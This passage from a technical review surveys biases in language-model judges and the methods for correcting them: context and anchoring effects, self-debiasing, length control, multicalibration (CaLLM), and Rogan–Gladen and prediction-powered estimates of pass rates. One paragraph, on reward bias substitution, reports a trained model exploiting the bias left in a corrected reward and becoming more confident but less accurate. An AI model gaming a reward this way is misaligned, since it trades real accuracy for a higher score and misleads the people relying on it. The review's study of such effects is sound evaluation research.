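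A follow-up on the code items replaced 50 evenly mixed judgements with 50 factual questions and answers. GPT-4.1 Nano's verdicts then shifted by 5 points instead of 30, and Llama 3.2 3B's by 18 instead of 45. The earlier judgements therefore mattered more than the length of the conversation.

The direction of the effect is unclear. The researcher concludes that judges move towards the prevailing verdict in the history, but the data don't fit this for negative histories. The bias score is the change in the probability of the history's prevailing answer, and it averaged −0.113 after mostly negative histories, so "No" became less likely. The examples are consistent with this. GPT-4.1 Nano was shown a comment that called an idea the dumbest ever, and rejected it ten times out of ten when judging it alone but accepted it ten times out of ten after a mostly negative history. The experiment is good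 evidence that earlier verdicts affect later ones, but it doesn't give developers a predictable shift to subtract.

### Does a judge bias itself as it goes?

In a second experiment, the history built up naturally as three small models judged all 21 items on a subject in one conversation, with their own earlier verdicts in view. The order was fixed, with the clearly good items first, then the ambiguous ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of "No" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. The researcher describes this as bias from the judge's own history.

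But the clearly bad items began at position 14, so an unbiased judge's "No" verdicts would have risen about as much, and the rise is not evidence of bias. Comparing each verdict with the verdict on the same item judged alone separates bias from the effect of item order. The average difference was only 1.5 percentage points and wasn't statistically significant. The judges may still have had some bias, because opposite shifts on early and late items could cancel out in that average.

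When good and bad items alternated, the verdicts showed no such trend, but they differed from the isolated ones by an average of 11.6 points. The researcher recommends mixing the order when separate conversations are impractical, but by this measure the mixed order distorted the verdicts more than the sorted one did.

Other studies also found that answers depend on the preceding conversation. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 answered some repeated questions differently in different conversations. This generally happened more often when the conversation stayed on one topic. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about allocating healthcare. They chose random allocation between two patients 83% of the time when all the questions shared a session, and 64% of the time when each question had its own session. Random allocation was the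 most common choice in both cases.

### An earlier score for the same answer

Some systems revise an answer until a judge accepts it, and leave the old score in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested this on eight models that rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One prompt called the text a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the team had picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings with this prompt than with one that left out these details. Ratings fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

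The judges had no indication that the earlier scores were random, and a genuine low score would be some evidence about a revised text. But a second judgement that depends on the first isn't an independent check. The team also had GPT-4.1 re-examine 222 marketing messages that an older model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when it wasn't shown the old label, but only 11.3% when it was.

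Telling the judge to ignore the earlier information had mixed results. On 219 other messages, adding a wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the instruction to ignore it, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the label. But when GPT-4.1 rated a summary, the earlier score lowered its rating by 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving the old score out of the prompt is simpler and avoids the problem.

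### Warnings and second looks

Some methods show the judge its earlier verdict so that it can look for bias. *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, from October 2026, compares one such method, self-debiasing, with bias-aware prompting. Bias-aware prompting warns the judge about one bias before it decides, for example by telling it that a longer answer isn't necessarily more correct. In self-debiasing, the judge first decides without a warning. It then reads its verdict, reasons about whether a named bias affected it, and decides again with that analysis in view.

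The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, with 500 items for each of seven biases. The table averages the three judges' results. It shows accuracy, except for position bias, where it shows how often the verdict stayed the same after a swap. The last column shows the results when an analysis from the fine-tuned, reasoning-based bias detector replaced the judge's own.

| Bias | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing | Separate detector |
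|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 88.5% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Position | 83.7% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 72.9% |
| Claimed majority | 91.3% | 93.9% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Positive tone | 83.8% | 86.0% | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Invented citations | 67.0% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Confident tone | 94.7% | 97.1% | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Neat formatting | 94.7% | 94.1% | 97.1% | 92.5% |

Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The warnings improved 13 and worsened 7. Many of the differences are small, and the paper reports two figures for Claude's consistency on the position test with self-debiasing, 91.8% in one table and 92.6% in another. Still, the warnings did better than the general debiasing instruction did in the CalibraEval tests, perhaps because these judges are newer and each warning describes a specific bias.

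The separate detector made all three judges less consistent on the position test, although its training included position bias. These judges did better when they analysed their own verdicts than when they used a specialised model.

Invented citations were the one case where the warning clearly beat self-debiasing. Of the 106 items that Claude got wrong with the standard prompt, the warning fixed 62 and self-debiasing only 28. In a typical self-debiasing failure, Claude recognised that a claim was false and its source unreliable, but still called its first verdict unbiased because the chosen answer was relevant to the question.

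Seeing the first verdict may have contributed to this, as seeing an earlier label did in the tests by Kapetanovic and colleagues. To test whether Claude was defending its own decision, the self-debiasing researchers told it that the verdict came from another model. Accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. But Claude saw the verdict either way, so this test can't show whether the verdict itself influenced the second decision.

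Self-debiasing might improve accuracy by giving the judge more time to reason rather than by removing bias. The standard prompt forbids any explanation, while the analysis proceeds step by step, which could help with the maths problems in the length test. For Claude, a control suggests that naming the bias matters. Accuracy on the length test rose by 0.8 points when the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", compared with 4.6 when it named length. Averaged over all seven biases, the general prompt produced just over half the gain of the specific ones. Gemma had the largest gain on the length test, from 76.4% to 91.6%, but the paper reports no such control for it.

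The tests for citations, confident tone and formatting have a more serious weakness. In all three, the wrong answer always has the suspicious feature and the right answer never does. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the citation test, even though it would also reject correct answers with genuine sources. The gains on these tests could therefore come from replacing one bias with its opposite.

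### When to judge in isolation

Starting a new conversation for each item is the safer default when verdicts should be independent, such as when a developer compares systems, estimates a pass rate or re-examines a rejected answer. Repeating the instructions each time costs more, but the new conversation removes the influence of earlier verdicts without anyone having to estimate it. Earlier messages belong in the prompt when they are part of what the judge is evaluating, such as the conversation a chatbot is replying to.

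Self-debiasing is worth trying when a developer suspects a particular bias and has labelled examples, including some where the right answer has the feature suspected of causing the bias. The developer should keep both verdicts to see how many errors the second one fixes and how many it introduces.

If separate conversations are too expensive, the developer can have the model judge a random sample of the batched items twice in isolation. If the batched verdicts differ from the isolated ones more often than the two isolated runs differ from each other, the conversation is affecting the results.

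## Correcting for the length, style and authorship of answers

Judging each item in a new conversation removes the influence of earlier verdicts, and swapping two answers removes the influence of their order. Neither method corrects a judge's preference for long answers, certain formatting or certain authors, because an answer's length, formatting and author stay the same wherever it appears.

Subtracting a constant from a judge's log-odds doesn't correct a bias towards longer answers if the answers are in random order. Suppose the log-odds for the first answer are 1 too high when it is longer and 1 too low when it is shorter. These errors average zero, so subtracting the average changes nothing. The correction has to depend on the pair, lowering the log-odds when the first answer is longer and raising them when it is shorter.

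The size and direction of the bias also vary between judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but no better. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, but it used a single prompt and dataset and warns against generalising. Some reward models favour short answers, and a fixed penalty on long answers would make them worse judges. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Skywork-Qwen-8B picked the right solution to a maths problem 84.9% of the time when it was concise and 71.0% when it was verbose.

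### Predicting the verdict at equal length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected a benchmark that ranks chatbots by how often GPT-4 Turbo prefers their answers to those of a baseline model on 805 instructions. Their method estimates what the win rate would be if both answers always had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

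log-odds of preferring the chatbot = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

The first term is the judge's general preference for chatbot *m* over baseline *b*. In the second term, ΔL is the chatbot's answer length minus the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function flattens large differences, so a difference of two standard deviations has only about a quarter more effect than a difference of one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction *x*.

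To correct the win rate, the method sets ΔL to zero, computes the probability for each instruction and averages the results. Suppose θₘ − θ_b is −0.4, φ is 1.2 and the instruction term is zero. If the chatbot's answer is one standard deviation longer, the log-odds are −0.4 + 1.2 × 0.76 = 0.51, so the probability that the judge prefers it is 63%. If the answers are equally long, the log-odds are −0.4 and the probability is 40%.

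Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking chatbots to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers, before and after the correction:

| Chatbot | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
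| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 chatbots in the comparison, the p-value for the increase was 0.07, so chance could explain it.

The regression needs no human labels because it is fitted only to the judge's preferences. But this means φ also captures anything correlated with length, including quality. The team demonstrated this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge preferred the resulting set only 3.7% of the time. The regression attributed the losses to shortness and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Penalising large values of φ lowered the estimate to 12.2%, still more than three times the actual 3.7%.

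The paper suggests adding further features to the regression to control for other biases. This should work for lists or headings, but it can't work for authorship when there is only one judge. All of a chatbot's answers have the same author, so a term for "written by the judge's own family" would be indistinguishable from θₘ, and the regression couldn't separate favouritism from better answers.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

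Length control corrects a win rate and requires knowing which chatbot wrote each answer. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct individual scores without that information. They assume a score is the sum of an answer's quality and a bias that depends only on its length. They estimate the bias by averaging the scores of answers with similar lengths, then subtract that average from the answer's score.

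Suppose answers of about 500 characters average a score of 1.0, and answers of about 2,000 characters average 2.2. Before correction, a long answer that scores 2.5 beats a short one that scores 1.7. Subtracting the average for each length leaves the long answer with 0.3 and the short one with 0.7, so the short one wins. The full method fits a smooth curve through the scores, giving most weight to the nearest lengths. For a judge that compares pairs, it fits the curve to the log-odds against the difference in length.

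Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The best variant, which also included a fixed penalty per character, raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points. A few models got worse, by about one point at most. Correcting for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases instead of length raised accuracy by 1.9 points.

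This is Batch Calibration with a separate average for each length, and it has the same weakness. It assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average. If the long ones are better, subtracting the curve removes that difference in quality along with the bias.

Removing a length preference can also show that a judge's choices depended on little else. In the maths test in *One Bias After Another*, an older reward model, DeBERTa, picked the right solution 83.7% of the time when it was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. After a correction cancelled the model's length signal, the figures were 46.6% and 45.8%, so the bias was gone but the model could no longer identify the right solution.

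### Giving superficial quality less weight

Length is one of several features that make an answer look good whether or not it does what the user asked. In 2024, Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, proposed measuring this "superficial quality" as a whole and subtracting part of it:

corrected score = P − α · Q

The corrected score is P − αQ, where P is the judge's score and Q is a score for superficial quality, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a polished answer that ignores the instruction has P = 0.9 and Q = 1.0, and a plain answer that follows it has P = 0.7 and Q = 0.3. With α = 0.2, the polished answer still scores higher, 0.70 to 0.64. With α = 0.5, the plain answer scores higher, 0.55 to 0.40.

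The team estimated superficial quality, Q, in two ways. First, they used the log-probability of the text under a version of the model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Text that is also likely under that version may be merely fluent. This method needs both versions of the model and their probabilities. Second, they prompted the judge to assess superficial quality separately, which also works with closed models.

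They tested both on LLMBar, which has one set of ordinary pairs and four adversarial sets in which the worse answer often looks better:

| Judge | Correction | Accuracy, ordinary pairs | Average accuracy, adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-davinci-003 | None | 70.0% | 43.6% |
| Text-davinci-003 | Probabilities | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4 | None | 88.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4 | Best of three prompts | 83.5% | 66.4% |

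Any method that marks down attractive answers does well on the adversarial sets, so the ordinary pairs are the better guide to everyday use. GPT-4 lost 4.5 points on the ordinary pairs. The probability correction also lost 3.5 points there when the team read Text-davinci-003's verdicts differently. Raising α above about 0.8 reduced accuracy on both kinds of pairs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people also value detail and fluency, so a correction shouldn't exclude these qualities completely.

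### CaLLM: matching human choices within groups

The methods so far need an assumption about how much higher a long or polished answer should score. CaLLM, the method in *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE*, estimates the amount from human choices. It compares the judge's confidence with those choices within groups of pairs, such as those where only the first answer comes from the judge's own model family. Because human choices are the standard, the judge can favour its own family as often as people do, which avoids the self-preference confound that affects label-free measures.

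An average over a whole group can hide errors that cancel. Suppose that in some pairs the judge has 80% confidence in the longer answer and people choose it 65% of the time, while in an equal number of pairs the judge has 40% confidence and people choose it 55% of the time. The average error is zero. CaLLM therefore divides the confidence scale into bands and defines the bias of a group *g* as the largest error in any band:

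bias(g) = max over bands I of | average of (Y − f) for pairs in both g and I |

*Y* is 1 if a person preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and *f* is the judge's confidence in the first answer. Multicalibration means that these errors are small in every chosen group and band, even when the groups overlap. The tolerance, α, applies to each error multiplied by the share of pairs it affects, so rare groups can have larger errors.

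The method has five steps:

1. Ask the judge once for its confidence that the first answer is better.
2. Compute an embedding of each answer and subtract one from the other, which leaves mainly the differences between the two.
3. Compress the result to between 4 and 32 numbers using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation.
4. Give these numbers and the judge's confidence to MCGrad, an algorithm that uses human-labelled pairs to build decision trees. The trees find regions where confidence and human choices differ, and adjust the confidence there.
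5. Apply the trees to new pairs and choose the first answer if its corrected confidence is at least 50%.

Nobody has to tell the algorithm which biases to look for. The paper proves a bound on the bias that can remain in a group:

bias(g) ≤ max over bands I of { ατ + P(I) · [λφ + ψχ] } / P(g, I)

P(I) is the share of pairs in the band, P(g, I) is the share in both the group and the band, and ατ is the tolerance multiplied by a measure of sampling noise. λ is the part of the judge's error that the inputs to the trees don't capture, and φ is the part of group membership that they don't capture. ψ measures how badly the trees approximate the group from those inputs, and χ measures the systematic error still visible in the inputs. Since these quantities are multiplied in pairs, CaLLM can remove a bias without identifying the group perfectly. But P(g, I) is in the denominator, so the guarantee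 is weak for rare groups.

Naming a bias means adding an input column that identifies the group, such as "the first answer is longer". Group membership is then fully known, so φ and ψ become zero and only the tolerance term remains. In the experiments, naming the groups reduced the length error by a further 32% on average.

A second result is that the verdicts CaLLM changes raise accuracy on average if the multicalibration errors left after correction are negligible. For example, if CaLLM changes 10% of verdicts and assigns each new one a 60% probability of being right, 60% of the new verdicts will be right, compared with 40% of the verdicts they replaced. Overall accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. Imperfect multicalibration reduces this guaranteed gain and can eliminate it.

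### How CaLLM compared with other methods

The main experiment used Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge. Each table cell shows the raw judge's result first, then the result after correction without named groups. The error measure sorts pairs by confidence, keeps a running total of the differences between confidence and human choices, and takes the widest swing in that total for the worst group.

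| Dataset | Pairs | Position error | Length error | Family error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 12.3 → 2.8 | 22.5 → 5.6 | Not measured | 63% → 69% |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 16.1 → 3.7 | 16.2 → 4.5 | 16.1 → 2.6 | 63% → 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 15.0 → 5.4 | 16.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 4.8 | 64% → 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 13.1 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 5.2 | 86% → 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 16.2 → 13.5 | 12.0 → 11.9 | 79% → 81% |

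CaLLM reduced the errors by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for family. The best results from the other methods were 36%, 22% and 31%. CaLLM's reductions depended strongly on the amount of data. It used four fifths of each dataset for fitting, which on MT-Bench was roughly 570 labelled pairs, and there the errors fell by only 1% to 17%.

Simpler methods had lower errors than CaLLM in three of the 14 comparisons, all on the two smallest datasets. On RewardBench, position error was lower with swap averaging (6.1) and with PORTIA (6.2), which interleaves pieces of the two answers in one prompt. Length control had the lowest family error on RewardBench (4.7), and swap averaging had the lowest family error on MT-Bench (10.5). Naming the groups lowered CaLLM's position error on RewardBench to 4.7. A method that corrects one bias can leave others in place. When the RewardBench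 test included all three biases and their combinations, swap averaging had an error of 11.7 and CaLLM had 7.3.

None of those methods used human labels, so part of CaLLM's advantage comes from having more information. Platt scaling is a fairer comparison because it uses the same labels to fit a line to the judge's log-odds, though it doesn't take the answers as input. On PKU, it reduced the position error from 12.3 to 5.3, but the length error only from 22.5 to 18.6. CaLLM did better than Platt scaling in all 14 comparisons. Two other multicalibration methods, which also used labels and embeddings, beat CaLLM in three of 14 comparisons.

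CaLLM's average accuracy gain over the raw judge was about 4.6 points, but this may be an overestimate. Dividing the judge's log-odds by a temperature can't change which of two options it picks, yet the paper reports that this scaling raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points on every dataset. The raw figures may therefore be too low, perhaps because of how the experiment counted a stated confidence of exactly 50%. CaLLM's average gain over the temperature-scaled judge was 3.2 points.

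CaLLM also works with closed judges, since it needs only the judge's stated confidence and can take its embeddings from another model. With a small separate embedding model, it still beat the best label-free method in 10 of 14 comparisons. Its main drawback is that it needs human labels. For a developer with only a few hundred labels, the MT-Bench results suggest starting with swap averaging.

### When the corrected score becomes a reward

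A model trained on a judge's scores will exploit whatever bias remains in them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred in training without the penalty.

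The team also proves that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or makes the reward worse. A model trained on the corrected reward will write answers unlike those in the test set, and the correction may behave differently on them. None of the 30 published corrections the team reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out these failures. The proof matters less for a judge that only ranks existing answers, unless developers then tune their chatbots to score well with it.

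### Is length a bias or part of quality?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that judges favour long answers mainly because those answers contain more information. When they repeated GPT-4's answers three times over, the judge preferred the originals, and answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. But detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. If the extra content is useful, a correction that compares answers as if they had equal length penalises the better answer.

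GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, so the main experiments measure GPT-4's preferences rather than readers'. The team's measure of information rises with the number of words, so it can't show that the extra words were useful. In one of the team's examples, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words on whether a tweet was offensive, while people preferred a concise one. The team proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which avoids having to model the effect of length but requires references of several lengths.

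Judges can favour the more informative answer even when it is wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that compare answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but only slightly above chance when it was wrong in half of them.

Soumik tested padding and completeness separately. Three of the five judges clearly favoured padded answers. On 25 pairs in which one answer was cut short, all five chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A good correction would remove the reward for padding and keep the reward for completeness. A correction based on word count alone can't do this, because padding and completeness both make an answer longer.

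One solution is to treat length as a bias only where the judge rewards it more than people do. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this on simulated ratings by subtracting the human score from the judge's score and regressing the difference on length. Length correlated at 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the judge's. For each standard deviation of length, the judge gave 0.23 points more than people did, and only that excess would need correcting. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* also includes length in its model of the gap between judges and people, and length was a significant factor for every judge in both of its datasets.

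CaLLM follows this definition, while length control tries to remove the effect of length entirely. This may partly explain why length control reduced the length error on PKU only from 22.5 to 21.2. If people prefer the longer answer, a prediction that treats the answers as equally long won't match their preference. Length control suits a leaderboard that chatbots shouldn't be able to climb by writing more, and CaLLM suits a developer who wants to predict what users will choose.

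Judges differ from people more on some features of style than on others. On 30 of Soumik's pairs with the same content, two people preferred markdown formatting to plain prose 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), however, reward models came closer to human preferences on structured answers than on the other features tested. The language-model judges in that study preferred flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, so flattery is a clearer case for correction.

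### Human labels that share the bias

People's choices can serve as the standard only if they reflect quality. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where users vote between chatbots, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

Suppose the longer answer is truly better in half of all pairs, but people choose it 60% of the time. If a biased judge's average confidence in the longer answer were 75%, CaLLM would lower it to 60%, removing most of the bias. But CaLLM would also raise an unbiased judge's average confidence from 50% to 60%, introducing a bias. In both cases the measured error would fall to zero, so neither CaLLM's error measure nor agreement with the same raters would reveal the bias.

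In *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences*, Daynauth and Mars (2024) found that people favoured models with longer answers. They called this a bias, but then adjusted a GPT-4 judge to agree better with those people. Their correction multiplies each model's win rate from the judge by its human win rate, and divides by the share of comparisons in which its answer was longer. In one task, the correlation with the human ranking rose from −0.27 to 0.45. The corrected score includes the human win rate, so some improvement was likely regardless of the judge's verdicts.

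Labels based on correctness avoid much of this problem. RewardBench uses verified labels instead of votes, so CaLLM's 7-point gain there can't come from copying voters' taste for length. For open-ended answers, a developer can test the raters before fitting the correction by showing them pairs in which one answer is a padded copy of the other. If they often choose the padded copy, a correction based on their labels will make the judge favor padding too.

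## Correcting a reported average instead of single judgements

A benchmark often reports only an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are good. A developer can correct that share by estimating how often the judge errs from a small set of human labels, without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Methods that do this leave every verdict unchanged, whereas the maps adjust each score. Unlike Batch Calibration, they also don't assume that good and bad answers are equally common.

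An uncorrected average can rank systems in reverse, which is worse than overrating all of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. Suppose a judge gets 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and scores other models by how often their answers match its own. Model A gets the same 84 right plus 4 more, so it shares 12 wrong answers with the judge and matches it on 96 questions. Model B gets the same 84 right plus 10 more, so it shares only 6 wrong answers and matches the judge on 90. Model B is more accurate but scores lower because it disagrees with the judge more often.

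### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

A judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that it passes. Its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it rejects, so it wrongly passes a share 1 − q₀ of them. If a share θ of the answers are good, the judge's pass rate is

p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ) · (1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, applied it to win rates between language models. They drew 10,000 plausible values for each rate instead of a single estimate, so the result would reflect the uncertainty in those rates.

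If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of 1,000 answers, the corrected rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.50. At that rate, the judge passes 450 of the 500 good answers and 150 of the 500 bad ones, which adds up to the 600 observed.

This judge's pass rate is too high for some systems and too low for others. It would give a system with 20% good answers a pass rate of 42%, but one with 95% good answers would get only 87%. The two kinds of error cancel when 75% of the answers are good. The judge also shrinks differences, so two systems that are really 10 points apart appear only 6 points apart.

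### Why the estimate can become unstable

The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the judge's pass rate on good answers minus its pass rate on bad ones. If the two error rates add up to one, J is zero. The judge then passes good and bad answers equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about θ.

The corrected rate becomes unreliable well before that point. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5 has a J of 0.1. If half of the answers are good, it passes 55% of all answers. Overestimating its specificity by 0.05 gives a corrected rate of 67%, and underestimating it by 0.05 gives 0%. The same errors with the first judge, whose J is 0.6, give 54% and 45%.

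Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With n judged answers, m₁ labelled good answers and m₀ labelled bad ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The first term comes from the judged answers and the other two from the labelled ones. For the first judge, with 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the 95% interval is 50% plus or minus about 10 points. Judging more answers would barely narrow the interval, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of 9 points.

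Lee and colleagues simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. Their interval, which includes small adjustments for limited samples, contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at the few true rates where the judge's errors nearly cancel out.

They also show how to divide the labels between good and bad answers. When most answers pass, the judge's errors on good answers matter more, so the developer should label more good ones. The best ratio is roughly

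m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

About ten pilot labels of each kind give first estimates of q₀ and q₁. For the example judge, the ratio is 1.15 at a pass rate of 60% and 0.19 at 90%.

The paper's example understates how many labels a developer needs for most uses. It gives about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide, but it assumes the judge passes 30% of the answers. At that rate the corrected pass rate is zero, and the interval loses its lower half because a pass rate can't be negative. When the same judge passes 60%, an interval that narrow takes about 640 labels.

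### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average by subtraction:

corrected average = judge's average − average of (judge's score − human score) on labelled answers

Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 1,000 answers, and people label another 200 answers drawn at random from the same source. People accept 100 of the 200, while the judge accepts 120, so the judge's average error is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Subtracting this error from the judge's pass rate on the 1,000 answers gives a corrected rate of 50%.

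The method doesn't need sensitivity or specificity and works equally well for ratings. The developer also doesn't need to know what causes the errors. If the judge favours long answers, the average error on a random sample includes the effect of length, because the sample contains long answers in their usual proportion.

A weaker judge makes this subtraction noisy. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

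corrected average = human average on labelled answers + λ · (judge's average on new answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

With λ = 0, this is just the human average, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. PPI++ estimates the λ that makes the variance smallest. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) shows that λ = 1/J turns the formula into the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The methods therefore differ only in how far they move the human average for each point of change in the judge's average. For the example judge, with 200 random labels and 1,000 other judged answers, the results are:

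| Method | λ | 95% margin | Human labels that would give the same margin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | ±5.7 points | 291 |
| PPI | 1 | ±6.8 points | 210 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | ±10.3 points | 91 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ and a maximum-likelihood fit of θ, q₀ and q₁ together both have the lowest possible variance. For ratings, one weight may not be enough. In their simulations, the intervals were narrower when they estimated the average human score separately for each judge rating.

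They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and a random tenth of each set of 414 to 494 votes served as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
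| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers most of the range from 0% to 100% is useless. In several cases, though, the intervals around the raw averages never contained the true win rate. These judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and Rogan–Gladen does worst with weak judges.

### When the labelled answers come from elsewhere

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the share of good answers differs between the two sets. It assumes that the judge passes good answers at the same rate in both sets, and likewise for bad answers. PPI needs the judge's average error to be the same in both sets, which random sampling from a single population ensures.

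Suppose the developer reuses labels from an earlier chatbot, 75% of whose answers were good. The example judge also passed 75% of them, because it wrongly passed as many answers as it wrongly failed. PPI would therefore estimate an average error of zero and leave the new pass rate at 60%, although the true rate is 50%. PPI++ would give about 67%, which is even further off, because it relies partly on the old human average. Rogan–Gladen would still give 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the share of good answers in the labelled set ranged from 25% to 75%.

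Because the method tolerates a different mix, a developer can also choose the labelled answers by type, for instance by collecting extra bad ones, whereas ordinary PPI requires a random sample.

But the judge's error rates can change too. If the new chatbot's bad answers are more persuasive, the judge's specificity might fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The judge would then pass 70% of the answers when only 50% are good, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate based on the old error rates would be 67%. This problem is likely when a judge has a length or style bias, because its error rates depend on how each chatbot writes. Lee and colleagues suggest extending the method to let error rates vary with such features.

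### Comparing two systems

Changing error rates are most dangerous in comparisons. A developer who has measured a judge's sensitivity and specificity once may want to use them for every new model, which saves a lot of labelling. Fiedler tested this shortcut on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the estimated difference and its 95% interval for two judges:

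| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw averages | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

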